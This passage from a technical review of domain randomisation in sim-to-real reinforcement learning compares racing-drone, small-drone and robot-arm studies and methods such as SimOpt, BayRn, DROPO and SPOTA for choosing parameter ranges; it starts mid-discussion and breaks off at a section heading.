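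The correction works through the joints, so it cannot reproduce a force that no joint command could imitate, such as a gust of wind on the body in mid-air. It also depends on recorded motion. Further training may lead the policy into movements that the recordings do not cover, where the correction is a guess. Singh's learned simulators probably failed for the same reason. Randomisation is still useful for the error that a correction leaves. For example, Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in ANYmal's estimated mass properties and varied those properties during training.

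### How much error the controller can tolerate

Whether randomisation is needed depends mainly on how large the real error is compared with the error a nominally trained policy can survive. The Laikago's delay was under 4 milliseconds, and its policies survived a delay of 16 milliseconds. The Minitaur's delay was 15 to 19 milliseconds, which would have brought even the Laikago policies to the edge of failure. Limits do not carry over exactly from one robot to another, but the difference in delay helps to explain why only the Laikago team could ignore it.

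Design choices, such as the stiff joints and the missing velocity estimate, also affect how much model error a controller tolerates. Changing the design is often an easier way to increase that tolerance than randomising. Tolerance also depends on the task. With the same robot and the same randomisation, Peng and colleagues could transfer sidestepping directly but had to adapt the policies for pacing and spinning.

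None of these studies measured how much of each type of error an unrandomised bicycle policy could tolerate. Without that measurement, we cannot tell whether the bicycle policy needed training with randomised noise, friction, mass or pushes, or how wide each range had to be.

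## Racing drones: how much robustness costs in speed

The quadruped studies compared policies with and without randomisation, but did not measure how the loss of speed grows as the randomisation ranges widen. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured this with two racing drones in *One Net to Rule Them All*. They trained policies with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% randomisation and flew each one on the real machine. An earlier drone racing study, *Deep Drone Racing* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019), randomised the camera images but not the physics.

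### The drones, the model and the reward

Both drones are quadcopters, which steer only by changing the speeds of their four propellers. One has 3-inch propellers and the other 5-inch. The smaller drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the larger one, and its motors spin about 50% faster. The track is a figure of eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 m wide.

The policy is a small feedforward network with three layers of 64 neurons. It receives the drone's position, velocity, tilt, rotation rates and motor speeds, and the location of the next gates, and it sets the four motor commands directly. In many other drones, the network outputs a total thrust and a rotation rate, and a conventional controller converts these into motor commands. Without that controller, the network itself must compensate for differences between the motors.

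The simulator computes thrust from the squares of the motor speeds and drag from the drone's velocity. The drone rotates when the motors' effects do not balance. For roll, the angular acceleration is

$$-k_1s_1^2-k_2s_2^2+k_3s_3^2+k_4s_4^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the speed of motor $i$ as a fraction of its maximum, and $k_i$ is the roll acceleration that this motor produces at full speed. Comparable equations describe pitch and yaw. The motors also take time to reach a commanded speed, with a time constant of about 0.04 seconds. The team estimated the parameters from manual flights.

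At each step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=d_{t-1}-d_t-0.001\,\|\Omega_t\|,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate and $\Omega_t$ is the rate of rotation. Hitting the ground or leaving the flight area earns −10 and ends the episode, and missing a gate also ends it. The return is therefore roughly the number of metres by which the drone has closed in on gate centres in 12 seconds.

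Each drone had four specialist policies, one for each value of $p$ (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). For these, the program multiplied each parameter by a separate random factor drawn uniformly between $1-p$ and $1+p$. A single general policy had to fly both drones, so its parameter ranges covered the estimated values for both. For example, thrust varied by a factor of three and the motors' time constant by a factor of ten.

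### Simulated and real results

Each policy flew the real drone three times, for 12 seconds each. Ferede and colleagues then repeated every flight in the nominal simulator from the same starting conditions. The returns and speeds below are averages over the three flights.

| Drone and training | Return, simulated | Return, real | Gap | Gates, simulated | Gates, real | Mean speed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
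| 5-inch, 0% | 99.3 | 13.0 | 86.3 | 59–60 | 8–13 | 7.3 m/s |
| 5-inch, 10% | 95.4 | 72.2 | 23.3 | 58 | 46–47 | 8.7 m/s |
| 5-inch, 20% | 89.6 | 71.3 | 18.3 | 58 | 48–49 | 8.1 m/s |
| 5-inch, 30% | 74.1 | 62.9 | 11.2 | 48 | 41–42 | 7.0 m/s |
| 5-inch, general | 77.5 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 53 | 46 | 7.8 m/s |
| 3-inch, 0% | 80.9 | 8.1 | 72.8 | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 3-inch, 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 18.3 | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s |
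| 3-inch, 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 14.1 | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5 m/s |
| 3-inch, 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 7.0 | 41 | 37 | 6.4 m/s |
| 3-inch, general | 69.8 | 49.3 | 20.5 | 42 | 31 | 6.4 m/s |

For both drones, the policy trained without randomisation had the highest return in simulation and by far the lowest in reality. This poor real-world performance was hard to predict from the nominal simulator, where the policy crashed in only 2% of 1,000 further runs on the 5-inch drone.

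As randomisation increased, both the specialists' simulated returns and the gap fell. On the 5-inch drone, the first 10 percentage points of randomisation reduced the simulated return by 4% but removed nearly three quarters of the gap. The last 10 points, from 20% to 30%, reduced the simulated return by 17% and the gap by only another 7 units. The real drone flew worse at 30% than at 20% because the simulated return fell by more than the gap did. Its mean speed fell by 19% between 10% and 30% randomisation, close to the 18% that the Laikago lost with its single set of ranges.

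The best setting depends on the measure. The 10% policy had the highest return on both drones. It also passed the most gates on the 3-inch drone, but the 20% policy passed slightly more on the 5-inch one. On the 5-inch drone, the 10% policy was faster but took a longer route, flying about 2.24 m per gate compared with 2.02 m for the 20% policy, based on mean speed multiplied by flight time.

This is partly because the reward counts progress towards gate centres, whereas the quickest route passes close to the edges. For the 5-inch model, the team calculated a theoretical best lap of 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 if the drone must pass through the centres. Their fastest trained policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. They concluded that the reward should encourage the drone to fly closer to the gate edges.

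The best width is known only roughly, because the experiment included no policy between 0% and 10%. A width of 5% might have been enough to avoid the failure, with less loss of speed. All three flights of each policy used the same trained network, so they cannot show how much of the difference between two rows is due to chance in training. The battery drained from full to nearly empty over the three flights, but returns with the randomised policies hardly changed, which is some evidence that they tolerated weaker motors. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position throughout, so these flights did not include the errors of an onboard camera.

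### Why the general policy was faster than a specialist

The general policy was faster than the 30% specialist on the real 5-inch drone, even though it trained on much wider ranges than any specialist and would be expected to be the slowest. It averaged 7.8 m/s and passed 46 gates, compared with 7.0 m/s and 41 or 42 gates for the 30% specialist. Its return was slightly lower, apparently because it passed further from the gate centres. It was also faster than the 30% specialist in both nominal simulators.

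The program used different parameter ranges and different sampling methods for the two kinds of policy. For a specialist, it drew each motor's error independently. For the general policy, it first drew a shared roll coefficient between 200 and 800, then let each motor differ from it by at most 50. It did the same for pitch, and gave all four motors the same yaw coefficient.

These schemes produce very different simulated drones. When all four motors run at full speed, a shared change in the roll coefficients cancels, because two motors push one way and two push the other. Independent changes make the drone roll when it should stay level. The published ranges imply the following standard deviations for the 5-inch specialists and the general policy.

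| Training distribution | Average roll coefficient | Unwanted roll at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent | 3% | 82 rad/s² |
| 30%, independent | 9% | 246 rad/s² |
| General, mostly shared | 35% | 58 rad/s² |

The general policy was therefore trained with far more variation in how strongly a drone responds to commands, but with less imbalance between motors than even the 10% specialist. It is probably fast because imbalance slows a policy more than variation in response strength does. A network without memory cannot learn which way a particular drone tends to roll, so it can correct the roll only after it begins, and must keep some motor power in reserve to do so. If the shared coefficient is high or low, a command still turns the drone in the intended direction.

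This is an inference from the ranges, and Ferede and colleagues did not test it. It agrees with the penalty formula for the linear regulator, which contains the parameters' whole covariance matrix and not only their individual widths. The bicycle team's correction to its friction coefficients also concerned how parameters vary together. But the two drone distributions also differed in thrust, drag and motor lag, and only one network was flown for each. Training a 30% specialist with shared draws would test the inference directly.

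The 3-inch drone's four estimated roll coefficients are 615, 598, 650 and 479, so one motor is much weaker in roll than the others. The general distribution never produces a difference that large, because no two motors can be more than 100 apart. On the real drone, the general policy passed only 31 gates, compared with 37 for the 30% specialist, and had the largest gap of any randomised policy. It may have had too little practice with unequal motors. However, it passed 42 gates in the nominal simulator with the same unequal coefficients, so the real drone must have differed from the model in some other way as well.

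The right mixture of shared and independent variation depends on what causes the errors. A draining battery weakens all four motors together, while a chipped propeller affects only one.

### Extra inputs did not clearly help

Memory had improved the policies for robot hands, so the team tried adding it here. Some versions of the network received the last one, two or three actions or states, spaced either 0.01 or 0.1 seconds apart. Others received the simulator's true parameters, either exact or with 10% or 20% noise. In 1,000 simulated runs each, none was clearly better than the original network.

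The versions given exact parameters are the most informative because they did not need to infer anything about the drone. A lack of information therefore probably did not limit the original policy. Its inputs already included the motor speeds and rotation rates, which may be enough to choose good commands on most of the simulated drones. Alternatively, training may have been too short for the network to learn to use the extra inputs. Ferede and colleagues list training time, the algorithm's settings and how they represented the parameters as possible causes. They did not test a recurrent network such as the LSTM used in the hand experiments.

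### Slower drones with well-measured parameters

The best amount of randomisation also varies between tasks. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) trained policies to make a 44-gram drone hover at a target. Their standard randomisation ranges were 10% for mass, 20% for inertia, motor response and thrust, 1 cm for the centre of gravity, and 15 degrees for errors in measured tilt. They then multiplied all these ranges by a common factor.

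| Width relative to standard ranges | Mean distance from target | Variation in motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| 1 | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | 71 mm | 0.055 |

Intermediate randomisation ranges again gave the best result, and the widest made the motor commands much less steady. But without randomisation this drone still flew level and stayed in the air, whereas the racing drones missed most of their gates. Its error was mainly in height, which the team attributed to small errors in mass and thrust. A constant correction to the motor commands might remove this error without any randomisation. The team trained with five random seeds at each width, so these results are less likely than the racing results to be due to chance in training.

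*What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that randomisation mostly made a policy less accurate when the model it was trained on was already good. A similar small drone, the Crazyflie 2.1, had to follow a figure of eight at up to 1.6 m/s. When the policy was trained with measured parameters and no randomisation, the drone's average horizontal error was 2.8 cm. The team then randomised one parameter at a time, around either the measured value or a value deliberately set 30% too high.

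| Parameter | Measured, varied by 10% | Measured, varied by 30% | 30% too high, fixed | 30% too high, varied by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 cm | 6.6 cm | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 cm | 5.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor time constant | 4.0 cm | 5.7 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |

Every kind of randomisation around the measured values increased the error. Randomisation made up for most of the effect of a wrong thrust coefficient, but not for a wrong mass, even though the range included the true mass. A 30% error in either of the other two parameters did little harm, so randomisation had little to correct. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomising only parameters that are influential and hard to measure accurately, much like the rule from the Laikago experiments.

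The two small-drone studies measured different errors, which may be why they appear to disagree about whether a calibrated model needs randomisation. The error in the hovering test included height, which accounted for most of it, but only horizontal distance was measured in the figure-of-eight test.

Other drone projects have also managed without randomised physics. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports that accurate measurement made it unnecessary to vary the drone's physical parameters. *Crazyflow* (2026) tested an unrandomised policy with a low battery, with a propeller guard removed, with 11 grams added (about 25% of the drone's mass) and on a different drone. It concluded that such policies "are not brittle". The changes made tracking harder, but a conventional controller also became substantially less accurate.

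Speed probably explains much of the contrast with Ferede and colleagues. A drone that hovers or follows a slow path has motor power to spare for correcting mistakes. A policy trained for the fastest possible lap uses that spare power to go faster, unless randomisation makes doing so risky in the simulator. Agile balancing tasks can show the same trade-off with modest randomisation. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated drone to balance an upside-down pendulum, with and without 10% variation in mass, inertia and motor response. The randomised policy had a 7% lower return during training, but when both policies were tested with varied dynamics, it scored 643 and the non-randomised policy scored 440. The test varied the dynamics within the same ranges as the training and did not include a real flight.

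### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Swift, the best-known racing drone, trained with recorded errors instead of randomised physics. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), it raced three human champions using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races, including at least half of those against each pilot, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second.

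The team first trained a policy in a detailed simulator that included aerodynamics, the battery and the low-level motor controller. They then flew it on the real track in three runs, which lasted about 50 seconds in total, and recorded two kinds of error:

- **Motion.** For each recorded moment, they computed the difference between the real and simulated acceleration. In further training, the simulator looked up the five most similar moments and added their average error to its own prediction.
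- **Position estimates.** At high speed, motion blur makes the drone's estimate of its own position drift. The team fitted Gaussian processes to this drift, which are statistical models that can generate new random errors resembling the recorded ones.

The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, a fifth as many as in the original training. Repeating the whole procedure changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

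Swift's training still used some randomisation. The team applied a fixed correction to the drone's motion, because those errors were largely repeatable, but varied the position errors randomly in a way fitted to real flights. This avoids making the policy cautious about drones unlike the real one, but ties it to a particular drone and track. The team needed motion capture on the race track to measure the errors, and warned that a change in lighting could make the vision system fail.

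Kaufmann and colleagues also compared their method with domain randomisation in simulation. The randomised policy completed the track under ideal conditions but could not finish a lap with realistic aerodynamics or position errors. Two limitations weaken this evidence against randomisation. The comparison included only one randomised policy, rather than several trained with different randomisation widths, and that policy lacked the real flight data used to train Swift. When every method received the model of position errors in a further test, the others completed more of the track, but only Swift's method finished it reliably.

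In the later paper *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), members of the same group added a small amount of randomisation, although they had accurate models. They varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%. Their drones raced in groups of up to four at speeds of up to 22 m/s, using motion capture to track their positions. The fastest solo run took 16.07 seconds for three laps, compared with 17.11 for a Swiss champion. The main comparisons concerned how the drones trained against opponents, so the results do not isolate the effect of the randomisation.

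### Winning with much wider ranges

Ferede's group in Delft took the opposite approach to Swift and also beat champion pilots. The group trained most of its drone's policies with 40% to 50% randomisation on nearly every physical parameter, as *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes. In April 2025, the drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones, and then a knockout tournament that included three human world champions. The organisers supplied the drones and allowed no motion capture or precise measurement of the track.

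The group brought several policies that balanced speed and reliability differently. The most reliable, trained with 50% randomisation on most parameters, took about 23 seconds for two laps and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The fastest took about 16 seconds and was trained with narrower ranges for some important parameters, including 15% for thrust and top motor speed. It was also the only one of these policies trained with the yaw coefficients of the four motors drawn jointly, as they had been for the general policy. However, the group also changed the reward, camera angle and starting positions for the fastest policy, and started its training from an earlier policy, so the extra speed cannot be attributed to the narrower ranges or the joint draws.

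Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the camera-based position estimates. The flight data help explain why the winning ranges were much wider than the 10% or 20% that worked best in the laboratory. On the fastest lap, which reached 28 m/s, the measured forces, rotations and motor speeds differed substantially from the nominal model. They mostly stayed within the limits that 30% randomisation would produce, but sometimes exceeded them.

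## Peg, drawer and pendulum: setting the range from measurements

The best amount of randomisation differed between drone projects, and engineers cannot know it in advance. Trying ranges by hand takes many training runs and tests on the real machine, so several methods choose the randomisation distribution automatically, mostly from measurements of the real system.

### Matching simulated runs to real ones

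Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, did this for two robot arms with a method called SimOpt. An ABB Yumi arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees, and a Franka Panda arm had to open a cabinet drawer by its handle. The randomisation distribution was a Gaussian, with a mean for each parameter and a covariance matrix that describes how widely the parameters vary and how they vary together. SimOpt repeats five steps:

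1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy three times on the real robot, and record the joint angles and the position of the peg or handle.
3. Draw 9,600 parameter settings and run the same policy in the simulator with each one.
4. Measure how far each simulated run departs from the real ones.
5. Shift the distribution towards the settings with the smallest differences.

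If $d(\xi)$ is the difference for parameters $\xi$ and $p_\phi$ is the current distribution, step 5 looks for the new distribution $p_{\phi'}$ that solves

$$\min_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{\phi'}}\big[d(\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\phi'}\,\|\,p_\phi\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each update small, because the policy learned on the old distribution and may behave erratically in simulators far outside it. For the peg the limit was 1, which lets the centre move by at most 1.4 standard deviations per update if the spread stays the same. The team made three updates from each set of real runs for the peg and 20 for the drawer.

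At first the robot missed the hole. It came much closer after one round of real runs, and after two it inserted the peg in 18 of 20 trials. The other robot at first pushed so hard on the drawer handle from below that its fingers opened, but after one round it opened the drawer in all 20 trials. SimOpt needed six real runs for the peg and three for the drawer, plus a cluster of 64 graphics processors. It needed only partial measurements, and nobody had to track how the rope was bending or compute a reward on the real robot.

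In the real-world tests, Chebotar and colleagues compared each policy only with its earlier versions, so the results do not show that SimOpt does better than a well-chosen fixed range. They did compare it with fixed ranges in simulation, where they varied the cabinet's sideways position. The policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 cm, but at 10 cm it reached the handle and never opened the drawer. SimOpt started from a narrow distribution and succeeded with a cabinet 15 cm away after three rounds and 22 cm away after five.

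The policy observed the handle's position, so one policy could have worked for every cabinet position. It probably failed because a wide range slows learning and training lasted only 200 iterations. Wide ranges caused a more basic problem in the peg task, where many simulated versions were impossible because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short.

### Other ways to choose the distribution

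SimOpt assumes that a simulator is good for training if its motion resembles the robot's. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, avoided this assumption. Their algorithm, BayRn, judges a distribution only by the real return of the policy it produces:

$$\max_{\phi}\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\phi),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

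Testing a distribution means training a policy and running it on the robot, so BayRn has to learn from few tests. After testing about five to ten randomly chosen distributions, it fits a Gaussian process to the returns measured so far. The fitted model predicts the return of untried distributions and the uncertainty of each prediction, and BayRn next tests the distribution with the highest expected improvement. The two test tasks were swinging a ball into a cup on the end of a robot arm and swinging up a rotary pendulum. For the pendulum, BayRn chose the means and variances of two masses and two lengths, eight numbers in all.

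The distribution that BayRn finds need not contain the true parameters. This can help when the simulator has structural errors, because an unrealistic mass may partly compensate for a missing effect. However, BayRn requires someone to measure the reward on the real system.

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, treated the choice as a problem of statistical inference. Given a real trajectory $\tau$, Bayes' rule combines the engineer's initial distribution with the evidence:

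$$p(\xi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau\mid\xi)\,p(\xi).$$

A simulator can generate trajectories but usually cannot compute $p(\tau\mid\xi)$, the probability of a particular trajectory given parameters $\xi$. BayesSim instead learns from many simulated examples which parameters tend to produce which trajectories, then uses the real trajectory to infer a distribution over the parameters. This distribution, called the posterior, is used for randomisation. In Ramos and colleagues' experiments, it worked better than randomising uniformly over the initial range.

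Other methods use a fixed set of recordings, so nobody has to run half-trained policies on the robot. In 2022 Gabriele Tiboni, Karol Arndt and Ville Kyrki proposed one called DROPO. It puts the simulator into a recorded state $s_t$, applies the recorded action $a_t$, and computes how probable the recorded next state is. It then chooses the distribution that maximises

$$\sum_t\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

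An earlier method, DROID, replays all the commands from a human demonstration and compares the simulated motion with the recording.

DORAEMON, which Tiboni and colleagues proposed in 2023, works without real data, like automatic domain randomisation, but makes the width of the distribution the explicit objective:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathcal{H}(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(\text{success})\ge\alpha.$$

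The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\alpha$ is the success rate that the policy must maintain in simulation. Parameters that hardly affect the task can therefore get very wide ranges. The engineer still has to assume that the real system lies inside the distribution.

### Why a policy's simulated score is too high

Training can sample only a finite number of simulators from any distribution, which leads to the simulation optimisation bias: the best score on the sample is partly luck. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define this bias for $n$ sampled simulators as

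$$b_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nJ(\pi,\xi_i)\Big]-\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The quantity $b_n$ cannot be negative because, on any sample, the policy tuned to that sample scores at least as well as the policy that is best over the whole distribution. Averaged over all possible samples, the tuned policies' scores give the first term and the overall best policy's score gives the second, so the first term cannot be smaller.

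In their illustration, a catapult will shoot a person straight upwards, on Mars with probability 0.3 or on Venus with probability 0.7. Gravity and the catapult's spring differ between the two planets, and the person must choose one spring setting that minimises the average height. With their numbers, the best setting gives an average of 30 m. Someone who samples one planet and tunes the spring to it will predict a height of zero, but such settings actually average 64 m. With 30 samples, the predicted height is on average only 0.9 m below the best achievable average.

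Nobody can compute the bias exactly for a robot, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much a policy loses to rivals trained on different samples, and use the result to decide when to stop training. Their procedure, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. Train a candidate policy on a sample of simulators.
2. Draw 20 new samples, and train a rival on each, starting from a copy of the candidate.
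3. Run the candidate and each rival in that rival's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record the rival's lead.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the average lead, with about 95% confidence.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat the procedure with larger samples.

Each rival has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If training finds the best policy for each sample, the rivals' average lead overstates how far the candidate is from the best possible policy, so the limit is conservative.

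The team tested SPOTA on two tasks: keeping a ball at the centre of a tilting plate and balancing a pendulum on a cart. Each step earned at most one point, and an episode lasted up to 2,000 steps for the ball and 2,500 for the pendulum. Training stopped with upper limits of 46 points for the ball and 55 for the pendulum. Policies trained only on the nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and all 10 with the pendulum. SPOTA's policies succeeded in most runs, but so did randomised policies trained without the stopping test. The experiment is therefore better evidence for randomisation than for the test.

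The limit applies only to new simulators from the same distribution. If the real system lies outside that distribution, the policy's loss can be much larger. A candidate can also pass the test only because the training algorithm failed to improve its rivals. The test also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains 21 policies.

A search over distributions has a similar bias. If BayRn tests ten distributions and keeps the one with the highest measured return, that return is probably inflated by chance. A fair estimate of the chosen distribution's performance needs new runs on the real system.

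### Four methods compared

*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO in sim-to-sim tests, where a simulator with hidden parameter values stood in for the real robot. The simulated robots were a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah", a two-legged walker and a humanoid, with 4, 8, 13 and 30 parameters respectively. Each method could use at most five recordings, about ten seconds of motion in total. The team then repeated the tests with noisy readings, and again with some parameters fixed at 20% below their true values.

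| Method | Needs from the real system | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| SimOpt | Runs with its latest policy | Humanoid, when readings were noisy or some parameters were wrong |
| BayRn | Runs with its latest policy, including the reward | Robots with eight or more parameters |
| DROID | Recorded commands and motion | Unstable results on the harder robots, especially the walker |
| DROPO | Recordings of the complete state | None, but slow and sensitive to one setting |

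All four methods solved the hopper task. DROID struggled on the walker because it replays commands without regard to what the simulated robot is doing. Once the simulated walker fell over, its motion gave little information about the parameters, and extra recordings sometimes made the result worse. DROPO also replays commands, but it keeps returning the simulator to recorded states, so errors cannot accumulate. It solved every task from a single recording. Resetting the simulator this way would not have worked for the peg, because nobody could measure the rope's shape and reproduce it in the simulator.

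SimOpt avoids the replay problem by running the policy itself, which reacts to the simulated robot's motion, but its results then depend on how good that policy is. When the team collected all the recordings with SimOpt's first, poor policy, the method failed on the walker. In the BayRn paper, Muratore and colleagues had warned that a policy which barely moves the system produces uninformative data, leading to bad parameter updates and then to another bad policy.

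BayRn started with results from ten randomly chosen distributions, which the other methods did not have, but it still did badly when there were many parameters. It outperformed the other methods on the hopper when one parameter was fixed at the wrong value, probably because it maximises return and does not estimate the true parameter values.

The results average only three random seeds, and the benchmark did not include a real robot. Even the errors described as "unmodeled" were wrong values of ordinary parameters such as mass. The methods may rank differently when the simulator lacks an effect, such as play in the gears.

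### What the guarantees require

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* proves that a fit like DROPO's eventually finds the true parameters. The proof makes these assumptions:

- One of the simulators describes the real system exactly, and the recordings contain the complete state.
- The simulator's predictions change continuously with its parameters, and the search stays within known limits.
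- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution in the search.
- Only the true parameters, with no spread at all, reproduce the real system's behaviour in the recorded situations.

As the number of recordings grows, the fitted distribution then converges to the true parameters and its width shrinks to zero. With enough data, domain randomisation becomes ordinary system identification. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how many recordings are enough. The minimum-probability assumption rules out common noise models such as Gaussian noise, but the basic result holds under a weaker condition.

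If no simulator is exactly right, the fit approaches the distribution that best predicts the recordings. The paper also bounds the resulting loss for a policy $\pi$ over an episode of $H$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Its proof gives

$$\text{loss on the real system}\;\le\;\text{loss in the fitted model}+2H^2\Delta,$$

where loss is measured against the best policy for that system. The quantity $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted probabilities of what happens next. It lies between 0 and 1.

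No policy can lose more than $H$, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below $1/(2H)$. For the 150-step episodes used to train the peg policy, that threshold is a third of one per cent. If the real system and the fitted model are both deterministic, $\Delta$ equals 1 as soon as the model mispredicts the next position by any amount. The bound therefore shows which kind of error matters but is of little use for predicting how well a robot will perform.

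### Wrong parameters that fit the data

Parameters other than the true ones often fit the recordings too. In an invented example, a cart of mass $m$ has a motor of strength $k$, so a command $u$ produces an acceleration of $ku/m$. Recordings of the empty cart determine the ratio $k/m$ but neither value separately. If the true values are $m=2$ and $k=4$ but the fit gives $m=1$ and $k=2$, the two carts move identically until someone adds a load of 1 kg. At full command, $u=1$, the real cart then accelerates at 1.33 m/s² and the fitted one at 1 m/s². If the randomisation distribution is narrow around the fitted values, training will include no cart that responds as strongly as the real one.

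When several distributions fit equally well, the 2025 guarantees show only that the result approaches the set of those distributions. They give no limit on the size of that set, and more recordings of the empty cart would not make it smaller.

Chebotar and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off in the peg task, where extra damping in the simulated joints could compensate for too much compliance, the tendency of a joint to give way under force. In the drawer task, the average friction of the handle rose from 0.001 to 2.13 during fitting. The robot then opened the drawer every time, but this does not show that 2.13 was the true value. A wrong value that reproduces the motion may be good enough for the same task, but it becomes a problem when the load, the speed or the policy's behaviour changes.

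The width of a fitted distribution can also mislead. DROPO's objective treats each recorded step as if it came from a separate draw of the parameters, so the fitted width describes how much the parameters seem to vary from step to step, not how uncertain the engineer should be about a constant value.

The one-number regulator shows the difference. If $a$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the disturbance has variance 1, the predicted next state has variance

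$$1+s^2x_t^2.$$

The fitted width $s$ is larger than zero only if the prediction errors are bigger than the disturbance alone would explain. With a large set of recordings from a system with constant $a$, this happens by chance about half the time. Otherwise, the fitted width is exactly zero, even though the estimate of $a$ still has some error. In the benchmark, DROID's distributions also shrank almost to zero width, because its search algorithm narrows them after settling on a solution.

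The confidence ellipsoid for the linear regulator avoids this problem because it stays long in the directions the experiments measured poorly. An accurate Bayesian posterior does the same. For the cart, it would keep all the plausible pairs with $k=2m$. If the engineer believed beforehand that the mass was between 0.5 and 4 kg, the predicted acceleration of the loaded cart would range from 0.67 to 1.6 m/s², which includes the true value. The engineer can also record the cart carrying a load, which separates the two parameters.

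### Ranges from language models and from real failures

A language model can propose ranges from general knowledge of physics and the task. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the reward function, trains an initial policy, and then varies one simulator parameter at a time to find the values at which the policy still works. The language model uses these limits to propose the randomisation ranges. On a real Unitree Go1 quadruped, the resulting policies walked 34% faster than policies trained with a reward and ranges designed by people. Because the language model also wrote the reward, this comparison does not show how much the ranges contributed. The limits also come entirely from the simulator, so they describe the policy's tolerance rather than the robot's likely parameters.

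*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses failures on the real robot to improve a vision-language-action model that controls a single arm on a table. After a failed attempt, a vision-language model examines the video and identifies which step failed and why. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and randomises only the conditions linked to the failure, such as the position of an object. It generates successful demonstrations in these scenes, trains the policy on them together with the original real demonstrations, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

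The team tested the robot on four tasks: picking up fruit, placing a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls, and putting a block in a drawer. Each figure below covers 80 real trials. The failure conditions are situations missing from the original demonstrations in which the robot had failed.

| Further training | Original conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| One hour of new real demonstrations | 91.3% | 71.3% |
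| Simulation with broad randomisation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Simulation centred on the failures | 93.8% | 90.0% |

The two simulation methods used the same network, training settings and amount of simulated experience, so the 12.5-percentage-point difference in the last column should come from the choice of distribution. This difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Repeating the cycle helped where failures remained. Success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80% after one round, then to 90% and 95%.

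The method depends on a correct diagnosis. In a separate test on 80 recordings, the vision-language model identified both the failed step and its cause on the first attempt in 69 cases and within two attempts in 74. The six it still missed involved small camera shifts or changes in lighting. The rebuilt scenes are also imperfect. Across 24 versions of the policy, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.76.

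The tests favour F4R to some extent because it trained on conditions like those used for the comparison. They show that the robot improved at what it had already failed to do, but are weaker evidence of how it would handle new failures. The reported variations on the fruit task were in object layout, lighting, background and clutter, so it is unclear how well F4R would correct errors in mass or friction, which are harder to recognise in a video. F4R also requires the robot to fail first, and dropping a bowl is much less serious than crashing a drone at 28 m/s.

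## Simulated walkers: training on the worst cases

F4R concentrated its training on conditions in which a real robot had already failed. Simulated robots can fall over without damage, so training can also search for such conditions before anyone runs the real robot. This approach was established by two methods from 2016 and 2017. EPOpt trains the policy only on the simulated runs that went worst, while robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second policy to push the robot off balance. The original experiments all took place in simulators, mostly with legged robots that move in a two-dimensional plane.

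### Learning only from the worst runs
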